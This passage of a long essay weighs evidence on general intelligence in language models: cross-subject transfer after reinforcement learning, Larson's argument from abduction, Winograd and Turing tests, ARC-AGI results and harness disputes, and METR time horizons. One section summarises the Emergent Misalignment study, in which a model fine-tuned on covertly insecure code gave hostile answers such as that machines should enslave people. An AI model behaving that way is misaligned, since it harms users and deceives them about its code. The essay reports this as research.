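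AlphaZero used a separate network for each board game, while Gato showed that one set of weights could hold hundreds of very different skills. Gato was much weaker evidence of transfer, because it learned its games and robot movements by copying recordings, largely of specialist programs that had each mastered one task, and it usually did worse than they did. Reed's group also tested whether this broad training helped with control tasks they had left out. It helped on some, but on the Atari game of boxing, a network that started from random weights learned better than the pretrained one, perhaps because the game looks unlike anything in the training data.

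### Training on one subject and testing on others

The question became urgent when developers turned to reinforcement learning, because they train on problems with checkable answers and hope for gains elsewhere. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a pretrained model with 14 billion weights only on maths problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives percentage scores.

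| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Detecting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The results in the imitation column come closest in these experiments to Larson's inverse correlation. The model became far better at maths but lost 27 points at following instructions, a kind of loss that machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The copy that learned by reinforcement from the same problems lost nothing on any test in the table, so the loss comes from the training method and not from a conflict between maths and following instructions. Huan and colleagues also found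 that imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement did. Reinforcement mostly raised the probability of connecting words such as "But" and "So".

The gains outside maths should be discounted somewhat, because a model fresh from pretraining has had no practice at answering test questions in the required form, and any further training may teach it to. The planning score rose by more than 50 points under both methods, which is suspiciously large for practice at algebra. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) partly separates learning the answer format from transfer. Its models learned to produce mathematical counterexamples, with a checking program for each theorem, and then took a standard maths test they had not trained on. The starting model scored 13%, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Imitation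 learning raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore a better estimate of transfer than the full 52-point gain.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. It compared 18 published models, most of them trained by reinforcement learning on maths or code, with the models they were built from. On average, the 18 models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere, where results ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Because the models also differed in data and training recipe, Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 40,000 problems each. Each copy was trained in one area: maths, code, or questions that need specialist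 knowledge, such as law and medicine.

None of the three copies improved significantly on the other two areas taken together, and the maths and code copies got significantly worse. Training on maths helped with code, but training on either one harmed performance on the knowledge questions. The copy trained on the knowledge questions improved at maths but got worse at its own subject. Hu and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning contains the ingredients of formal reasoning, but it could equally be that law, finance and medicine have so little in common that training on a mixture of them teaches no particular skill. As training went on, the gap between gains in the training subject and gains elsewhere widened. Gains did not transfer better in larger models.

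The two groups probably disagree partly because they started with different models. Huan and colleagues used a raw pretrained model, which can improve a lot from almost any practice at reasoning. The small model in the cleaner experiment had already learned to imitate a strong reasoning system, so it may already have learned the general lessons. The starting point does matter, because when Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training on a different model with 3 billion weights, scores outside maths rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain, compared with 6.5 points in maths.

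Other experiments show that transfer depends on which subject comes first. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four subjects by statistically guaranteed accuracy. Training on maths carried over best to the other subjects, but training on those subjects helped maths little or not at all. Training on SQL, the language for querying databases, lowered the guaranteed maths score by about four points. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, reports that training on maths or simulation tasks brought no gain on logic puzzles. Cheng, one of the researchers, suspects that models see a lot of maths during pretraining but much less of this kind of logic, so logic needs separate training.

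The most important transfer question for the optimists' case is whether practice on problems with automatically checkable answers improves other work, because most jobs don't have such answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For chat requests with no single right answer, it used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training on chat this way improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths did. But models trained with a right-or-wrong checker soon stopped improving at open-ended requests, whatever prompts they practised on. If this holds for larger models, maths and programming are a poor route to general competence, although ordinary conversation may be a surprisingly good one. Developers would also depend on reward models, which learn people's biases along with their preferences.

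Controlled training experiments can show what caused a gain, which correlations cannot, but only for the models and amounts of training that researchers can afford to test. These experiments gave models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights a single short course of training, far below the scale of frontier systems. The subjects used to test transfer were also not new to the models, since pretraining had included text about law, code and medicine. Reinforcement learning may therefore have drawn out abilities that were already there, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether models can learn a kind of work that is missing from their pretraining text.

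### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones in ways no one intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that machines should enslave people. The original model almost never gave such answers.

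In the control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad change in conduct did not appear. So learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause the change. In the main experiment, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write such code, and applied this across subjects.

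Betley's group changed a language model's behaviour across many subjects by training it on one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that narrow training has only narrow effects. All of a model's abilities and habits share one set of weights. The effect was much weaker in some other models, though, and it concerns a model's behaviour rather than its abilities. A few thousand examples can easily change a tone the model learned in pretraining, but they cannot supply knowledge of surgery. The spread of bad behaviour therefore does not show that skills spread as readily.

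### General models against specialised ones

If ability carried over completely, nobody would need special designs for molecules or tables. Engineers have traditionally built assumptions suited to the data, called inductive biases, into each kind of network. A network for graphs, for example, gives the same answer however the nodes are numbered, because the numbering is arbitrary. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, time series, chemistry and protein structure, to see whether language models can do without such designs. It found no evidence that they can in general.

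Language models came close to the standard methods for tables when there were only a handful of examples to learn from, and they did better than specialised methods at filling gaps in databases of facts whose entries have written descriptions. Training on general text helps in these cases, since a model that has already learned what "blood pressure" means needs fewer rows of a medical table. This advantage shrinks when data is plentiful, and some apparent successes did not hold up under testing. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems and found that the much smaller systems that remained predicted as well or better. Fatemi and colleagues kept a graph and a question the same and changed only how they wrote the graph out as text, which moved accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A model that had grasped the structure of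 the graph should have been equally accurate with each version. Some strong results on tables may also come from memorisation, because the tables were on the web.

Researchers in different fields have responded similarly. Protein models now receive an explicit code for the molecule's three-dimensional shape, and chemists have attached graph tools to models that lost track of rings and branches when they read a molecule as a string of letters. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved rather than disappeared. Often the language model writes a program that calls a specialised method to do the calculation. He does not count this as the language model replacing the specialised method, which is fair if the question is what the model's own network can compute. The distinction matters less to whether language models are sufficient for general intelligence. A statistician also leaves the arithmetic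 to software, and this doesn't count against her general intelligence if she can choose the right method and notice when the answer makes no sense.

TabPFN is also a general learner, but it uses no language. It is a network pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables, and with light adaptation it has worked on forecasting and competed with well-tuned graph networks. One inductive bias therefore works for several kinds of data, as the learning theory allows, though it differs from a language model's. Rezaee alone chose the papers for his review, and a check against a second rater showed only moderate agreement. Several of the experiments used language models from 2024 or earlier. His review is better evidence that text is poorly suited to some kinds of structure than that the models of 2026 will fail on any particular data set.

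### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the picture of intelligence as a single quantity, of which each model has more or less, though the common factor in benchmark scores seems to support it. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", far above people in some respects and far below them in others. They prefer to speak of familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it works and behaves like ours. AI is the strangest that people have met, because it shares neither our biology nor our evolutionary history, so we should expect its errors to look bizarre.

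Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program confidently mislabels it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. But they cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which found that image classifiers respond consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see. On this view, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle is like falling for an optical illusion. We don't conclude that people lack general intelligence because they fall for illusions, though a creature immune to illusions might find our mistakes ridiculous.

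For the same reason, they make it a rule not to judge how general a system's intelligence is from a single strong result, such as a high IQ score, or a single odd failure.

Models can have very uneven abilities even when their test scores share a strong common factor, meaning that scores on one test predict scores on others. One reason is that factor analysis compares models with one another and ignores the gaps between tasks. Suppose that three models score 70, 80 and 90 on algebra, and 10, 20 and 30 on reading a clock face. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation, but every model is 60 points worse at clocks than at algebra. A test that all models fail contributes nothing to a common factor, because its scores don't vary.

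For language models, though, the ban on inferring other abilities from one success is too strict. A correlation of 0.7 between two tests means that the score on one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. A model that leads in maths will probably rank well on other established benchmarks too, but we can only guess its absolute score on a task that nobody has tested. The ban on inferring a lack of general intelligence from one failure is sounder, provided that the failure is isolated. Failures that recur across many tasks would be evidence of a missing ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense of "general" is also looser than AGI, which requires the range of things that people do. A model that cannot read a clock may have a great deal of general intelligence by their definition but still fall short of AGI, because most adults can tell the time.

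## Tests of common sense and of unfamiliar tasks

The transfer experiments tested models on subjects covered in their pretraining text. Everyday life also includes situations that nobody has written about, and Larson's second argument is that machine learning cannot deal with them. This argument concerns kinds of inference, so it could be right even if his argument from bias is wrong.

### Larson's argument from abduction

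Larson follows the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain makes streets wet and it is raining, the streets are wet. Induction generalises from past cases, as when someone who has seen wet streets after every shower expects them after the next one. Abduction guesses at an explanation for an observation. In FARSIGHT's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson gives the example of a person who sees wet streets and supposes that it has been raining. A burst fire hydrant could also explain the water, so the person looks for more evidence and keeps or replaces the guess. TechTalks' review *Abductive inference* continues the example. The sun is out, the pavement is dry and a street-washing tanker is parked down the road, so the tanker probably wet the street.

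Larson thinks people do this all the time. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger's 2021 review of his book in The New Atlantis, lists his examples, from Copernicus putting the Sun at the centre of the planets to an ordinary person recognising an azalea. Understanding language is another example, which Hasselberger illustrates with a sentence from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Hardly anyone notices that "it" could mean the bathtub, because nobody would put a dry raincoat in a wet bath.

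Larson argues that machine learning can't produce common sense because it relies on induction, finding patterns in past examples, while common sense depends on abduction. He told TechTalks that deduction, induction and abduction are "formally distinct", so none reduces to another, and combining deduction with induction doesn't produce abduction either. In his view, more data and faster computers therefore improve machines only at tasks that induction can handle, which is why he writes that the field's successes are not incremental progress but "picking the low-hanging fruit".

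He doesn't rule out machines that perform abduction. He told FARSIGHT that nature has produced general intelligence, so people should eventually be able to as well, but that the present approach is missing something.

### Whether training by induction can produce abduction

Statisticians have a standard way to choose between explanations. The probability of an explanation *h*, given an observation *o*, is

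$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{P(h)\,P(o \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(o \mid h')}$$

Suppose that on any morning there is a 10% chance of rain, a 1% chance of a washing tanker and a 0.1% chance of a burst hydrant, and that each would certainly wet the street. If the street is wet, there is then a 90% probability that rain is the explanation. Suppose also that the pavement would be dry 1% of the time after rain, 90% of the time after a tanker and half the time after a burst hydrant. If the street is wet but the pavement is dry, the probability of rain falls to about 10% and the probability of a tanker rises to 86%.

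Larson told TechTalks that Bayesian networks, which do this calculation on a large scale, are variants of induction, and in his book he calls them "abduction in name only". There is good reason to agree with him, because the formula compares only the explanations that someone has put into it. It can't come up with a new one, such as a film crew having hosed down the road to make it shine at night. Larson says nobody knows how to program that part of abduction.

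But a language model doesn't choose from a fixed list. Asked why a street might be wet on a dry day, it writes its own explanations, and one may be that a film crew sprayed it with water. One can call this induction because the model learned to write by predicting text, but that describes its training, and the question is what the trained model can do. Natural selection only kept what worked, without forming hypotheses, yet it produced people who form them. If Larson accepts this, he can't also hold that a process without abduction can never produce a system that performs it.

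His claim that with machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data" is harder to dismiss. Written text contains an enormous number of finished abductions, in detective stories, medical case notes and discussions of why a program crashed. A model might have learned to repeat those and nothing more. Hasselberger, who is sympathetic to Larson, makes a point that cuts the other way. He thinks that abduction has what programmers would call a well-defined objective, since a guess at an explanation is right or wrong, and that one can imagine training an algorithm to meet it. (He thinks that common sense also includes things with no such objective, such as starting a friendship or playing "pretend" with a child.)

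Experiments have not found the barrier that Larson's argument predicts. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), published a year before Larson's book, Bhagavatula and colleagues gave programs the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what had happened in between. The best program picked the more plausible explanation 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for random guessing.

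Medical diagnosis is a harder test, because a patient's symptoms don't come with two explanations to choose from. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The model or doctor read a brief description, asked questions, ordered tests and finally named a disease. OpenAI's model o3 was right in about 79% of cases, and a group of experienced doctors in about 20%. The comparison favors the model, since the doctors had to work without search engines or colleagues, and journals choose such cases because they are unusual. The published cases may also have been in the models' training data, but many of the newest ones appeared after that data ended, and the results on those were similar. Even so, o3 was going from observations to explanations and revising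 them as results came in, which is what Larson described people doing in his wet street example.

*Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) asked models for hypotheses that would explain observations about small invented worlds. Some facts about each world were missing, and the pretraining text could not supply the answers. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, managed in simple worlds. In more complicated ones they had trouble finding good hypotheses, including the simplest one that explained every observation, and neither worked examples nor reinforcement learning fixed this. The result looks more like a skill that weakens with difficulty than one that is absent. But the invented worlds are a better check on Larson's "in the data" objection than the medical cases, and the models did worse on them.

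### The tests that sceptics proposed

Critics of AI have proposed several tests that they expected machines to fail without common sense. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an improvement on the Turing test. Each problem is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small," "it" is the suitcase. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who had used such a sentence around the time of SHRDLU. A program that picks the same noun for both sentences in a pair gets exactly half of the sentences right, and grammar doesn't help because it is the same in both.

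In a 2016 competition the best program got 58% of a related set of problems right, not far above guessing. Language models then passed the test within about three years. In early 2019 GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the standard collection of 273 sentences without having been trained on such problems. Its makers replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and took the version to which the model gave the higher probability. Later that year another model, RoBERTa, reached 90.1% after researchers trained it further on a large set of similar sentences. People get a little over 90%. In 2020 GPT-3 came within about two points of RoBERTa without this further training, although Brown and colleagues warned that some of the sentences had been in its training text.

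The larger set, WinoGrande, had about 44,000 sentences. Its makers had filtered out many that a program could solve by noticing which words tend to occur together, as "lion" and "predator" do, regardless of the rest of the sentence. RoBERTa scored 79% on this set and people scored 94%, so part of the success on the original sentences came from word associations. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan and colleagues, including two of Levesque's original collaborators and Gary Marcus, accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense.

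When FARSIGHT asked Larson whether people redefine intelligence each time a computer catches up, he chose a different test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine is intelligent if a person who converses with it takes it for a human being. He said this test "still holds". Turing expected that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes. At a Royal Society event in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which Larson called a fraud, fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. According to The New Atlantis, it did so by posing as an unruly Ukrainian teenager with imperfect English, which excused its evasions and odd replies.

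Jones and Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a stricter version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge had two text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Judges should choose a perfect imitation half of the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who used slang, but 36% of the time without that role. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

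The shy young person resembles Goostman's teenager. Five minutes of small talk also falls far short of the "empathetic and understanding" conversation that Larson said machines couldn't hold. Hasselberger suggests why small talk might never be enough. He thinks people talk in order to joke, to make someone welcome or to change a mind, often without knowing at the start where the talk will go, and that understanding this takes a life in which such things matter. A longer test with expert judges would be fairer to Larson, but he endorsed the Turing test without those conditions, and a machine has now passed it against a real person.

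Larson's last language test is about word order. He told FARSIGHT that there is a big difference between "me riding a horse and a horse riding me", and that a language model would not get it, because it has no sense of compositionality, the way words combine into the meaning of a sentence. Earlier systems did have this fault. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another tended to answer yes whenever the two shared their words. The models accepted, for instance, that if the actor paid the doctor, the doctor paid the actor. In 2022 image generators asked for a horse riding an astronaut usually drew an astronaut on a horse.

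These mistakes come from relying on what is usual. A man on a horse is far more common than a horse on a man, so a program that looks only at which words appear, not their order, will pick the usual scene. Current chatbots handle the reversed sentence easily and can explain what the horse's weight would do to the man's back. Larson did not specify a set of problems or a pass mark, so there is no date when his test was passed, but programs began to handle his example correctly soon after he gave it.

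Larson also proposed a test without language, in which cars and robots would have to find their way through open, changing surroundings. He said that the best robot in the world, set loose on a city street, would cause an accident within minutes. Companies now carry passengers in driverless taxis in several cities, within areas they have chosen. Larson had allowed that cars might do well in a well-mapped place such as Palo Alto, and he meant his test for unfamiliar rural roads.

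### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A system can prepare for these tests, which is a weakness they share. François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* centres on this problem. Because practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Larson adopted this distinction between skill and intelligence in Mind Matters' *The Fiction of Generalizable AI* (2025) and compared it to psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems.

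Chollet's full formula uses lengths of computer programs to measure each quantity. Stripped down, it says

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two players each start with 1,000 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50,000. If a hand counts as one unit, knowledge and practice total 1,050 units for the first player and 51,000 for the second. Dividing their equal skill by these totals makes the first player about 49 times as intelligent on this task. A third player also needs only 50 hands, but had already read a million units of writing about card games. That player's score is about a twentieth of the second player's.

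The third player resembles a pretrained language model. Such a model may learn a game from two examples, but it has already been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. People disagree about how much of that should count. In November 2026 the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, remarked that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while cars with vast amounts of driving data still can't drive everywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Nobody knows how to measure the prior knowledge of both in the same units, and the formula's result depends on that measurement.

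### One puzzle in words

Chollet avoided the problem by designing puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), consists of coloured grids. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each task has two to six demonstrations in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. The grids have at most 30 cells on a side and ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so practice on one should not help with the next. The rules rely on things that young children know, such as that objects hold together.

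In one simple task of this kind, each grid has five rows and five columns. In the first demonstration, a red square moves from the top row to the bottom row of the same column. In the second, a blue square moves from the middle row to the bottom row. Several rules explain the first demonstration, but most of them don't fit the second.

| Possible rule | Top row to bottom row | Middle row to bottom row |
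|---|---|---|
| Move the square down four rows | fits | fails (it would leave the grid) |
| Turn the grid upside down | fits | fails (the middle row stays put) |
| Let the square fall to the bottom | fits | fits |

The new grid has two green squares in one column, in the top and middle rows. Neither demonstration had two squares. Someone who has only noted that squares end up in the bottom row will put both in the same cell, while someone who thought of falling objects will correctly stack them in the bottom two rows. Solving the puzzle requires inventing an explanation, checking it against the evidence and replacing it if it fails, so ARC tasks test abduction as much as learning.

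### The scores

ARC was very hard for machines for five years. Scaling did not help at first, and GPT-3 scored zero. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the first version, and a preview of o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that it then released harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. In the foundation's trials, the average person solved about 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and each task was solved by at least two people.

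| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | best model | about 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | best model | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | best model | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
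| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

(A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its choices.)

Much of the gain on ARC-AGI-2 came from what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls refinement loops. A program proposes a rule for one puzzle, tries it on the demonstrations, uses the errors to improve the rule and repeats. In December 2025 the best of these loops, which a company called Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 per task (ARC Prize, 2025). Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. This process is very close to Larson's description of a person correcting a hypothesis about the wet street. He might answer that engineers built the loop, so the system did not come up with checking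 on its own. That objection is fair for Poetiq's system, but it is harder to make about a model that decides for itself what to try next.

ARC Prize (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar worlds, similar to video games, that people find easy and even fun. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to try things, work out what its moves do, decide what counts as winning and plan how to get there in as few moves as it can. ARC Prize keeps the games for the real test hidden so that nobody can memorise them. People can solve all the games.

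In the spring of 2026, the best models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, and that the ARC Prize Foundation found the same kinds of error across 160 of their games. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. When FARSIGHT's interviewer remarked that a chess master would adapt quickly to shogi while a chess program would have to learn it from the beginning, Larson replied that chess masters surely don't play a million games to become masters. Astra, however, learned games it had never seen in fewer moves than most people need.

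This is the strongest single result against his second argument. It also meets the standard he set in Mind Matters in 2025, when he wrote that AI should mean machines doing tasks they have never seen and nobody has prepared them for, and that such systems had not materialised. But he could still object that the models were prepared, since the foundation publishes sample games and developers can train models on similar ones without ever seeing the hidden games. His older objection that games are closed worlds with fixed rules also applies. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying, "Manhattan isn't Atari or Go". An ARC-AGI-3 game hides its rules from the player, but they are still fixed, and unexpected events such as a lorry breaking down don't change them.

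### One model, two harnesses

The gap between Astra's two scores set off an argument about what the test had measured. With the standard harness, the model starts each move with only the notes it chose to keep. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model "saturates" the test. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gave the sceptical view.

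On the standard harness, Astra's score rose with reasoning effort, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at the maximum. On OpenAI's harness it was between 98.4% and 99.9% at all of these settings. The most likely explanation is that without its earlier reasoning the model had to keep working out the game again, and more effort partly made up for this. More effort also reduced the cost of the whole test, from about $48,000 at medium to about $26,000 at the maximum, because a model that has worked out a game needs fewer moves.

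Constantin's headline overstates the case. OpenAI's harness keeps and condenses the model's earlier thoughts, but nothing in its description suggests that it contains any knowledge of the games, so the model worked out the rules itself. The standard harness is the right one for comparing companies because it treats every model the same. But it is a strange way to test for human-level ability, because it takes away the model's memory of its own thoughts, and people keep theirs.

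The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from before Astra's release, asked whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were a temporary artefact that better memory would remove. That seems to be partly true. On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, so better memory management can't be the whole explanation. Memory still mattered in December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the foundation's year-end results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its developer's harness and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

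These results bear on whether present methods are sufficient, because a memory added around a language model is hard to class as either an extension of those methods or a new one. The addition here is small, since storing and condensing a record is ordinary engineering and nobody changed how the network learns. The memory also lasts only as long as the game, and the results don't show that playing one game would improve Astra's play in later ones.

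### Moved goalposts or poor tests

When a machine passes a test that sceptics proposed, they usually say the test was never a good one. Optimists call this moving the goalposts. Each side has been right about some tests, and both can be right about the same one.

When an obviously narrow program can pass a test, that is a clear sign that the test doesn't require general intelligence. This has happened with ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant reported in September 2026 that a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in about four hours on a single graphics processor, solved around 76% of the public tasks. The network can do nothing but solve these puzzles, yet it matched the o3 preview's score, though on a different and probably easier set. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which was therefore a better test, but specialized programs have since caught up there too. Yi-Chia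 Chen, who had the top score in the foundation's 2026 competition, reached 91.25% without internet access and with freely available AI, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Four teams scored above 85%.

The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, more than Astra scored on the standard harness, though the conditions differed. An earlier entry by the same team used a small language model that played by writing and running programs. That entry was purpose-built, but its language model isn't narrow in the way Cognizant's network is.

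None of this proves that Astra or Claude passes the tests in a narrow way. But the score alone can't show whether the ability behind it is narrow, so other evidence is needed. Deep Blue and Kasparov were scored the same way at chess, though only Deep Blue's ability was narrow.

The best way to tell general ability from preparation would be to take a model that has passed a test and, without changing it, give it a new test of the same ability in a form its developers have not seen. The model should do well straight away if its first result reflected general ability, and its score should collapse if that result reflected preparation. Something like this has happened twice. The o3 family did well on ARC-AGI-1 and then scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.5 solved more than a third of ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, and its successor Opus 4.7 got less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3 the following spring. People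 find both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 manageable, so the results from 2025 and early 2026 favoured the sceptics. However, ARC-AGI-3 also adds exploration and a long sequence of moves, and some of the collapse with the standard harness was probably a failure of memory.

The foundation's technical report concluded that the reasoning of 2025 models was still limited to what their knowledge covered. It also concluded that this had produced new forms of contamination, in which a model benefits from having seen the benchmark's style, even if it hasn't seen the answers. In one case, the team noticed Gemini 3 correctly using ARC's colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

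The sceptics' position has problems as well. Machines took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Developers worked harder on each new test, which could explain the shorter times even if they were only learning each test in turn. But the times would also shorten if models were becoming better at new tasks in general. Larson's own record is also not very good. In the FARSIGHT interview he said that a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him that a machine was intelligent. He has never said which test would be legitimate, and after models passed the ones he mentioned, he moved to a different complaint.

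Chollet, by contrast, publishes the next test before he dismisses the last one. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into language models. He said this on a podcast in 2024, before any such model had done well on his tests, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks now. When the o3 preview succeeded that December, he called it a genuine breakthrough, and said that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. In 2026 his foundation, ARC Prize, still defined AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and did not claim that Astra had it.

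His criterion is a good one because a system can't meet it by preparing for a particular test, and because sceptics have to produce a new task to keep the argument going. By that standard the gap is smaller than it was in March 2026, but people can still find tasks that fall in it. LeCun's examples, housework and driving anywhere, are easy for people, although they involve the body as well as thought.

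The next test will be ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans for the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas, not just known ones. This is close to Larson's point about Copernicus. The scores on the first day, from models that finished training before anyone had seen the tasks, will be more informative than the scores a year later. If most adults can solve the tasks and the models can't, Larson and Chollet will have found another piece of common sense that machines lack. If the tasks need ideas that few people ever have, a low score won't show that the models fall short of human-level intelligence, because most people would fail too.

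## Systems at work: wide ability with gaps

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 take a person minutes, but jobs involve tasks that take hours or months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half of the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

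To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The model then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. In outline the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

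where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to the same thing.

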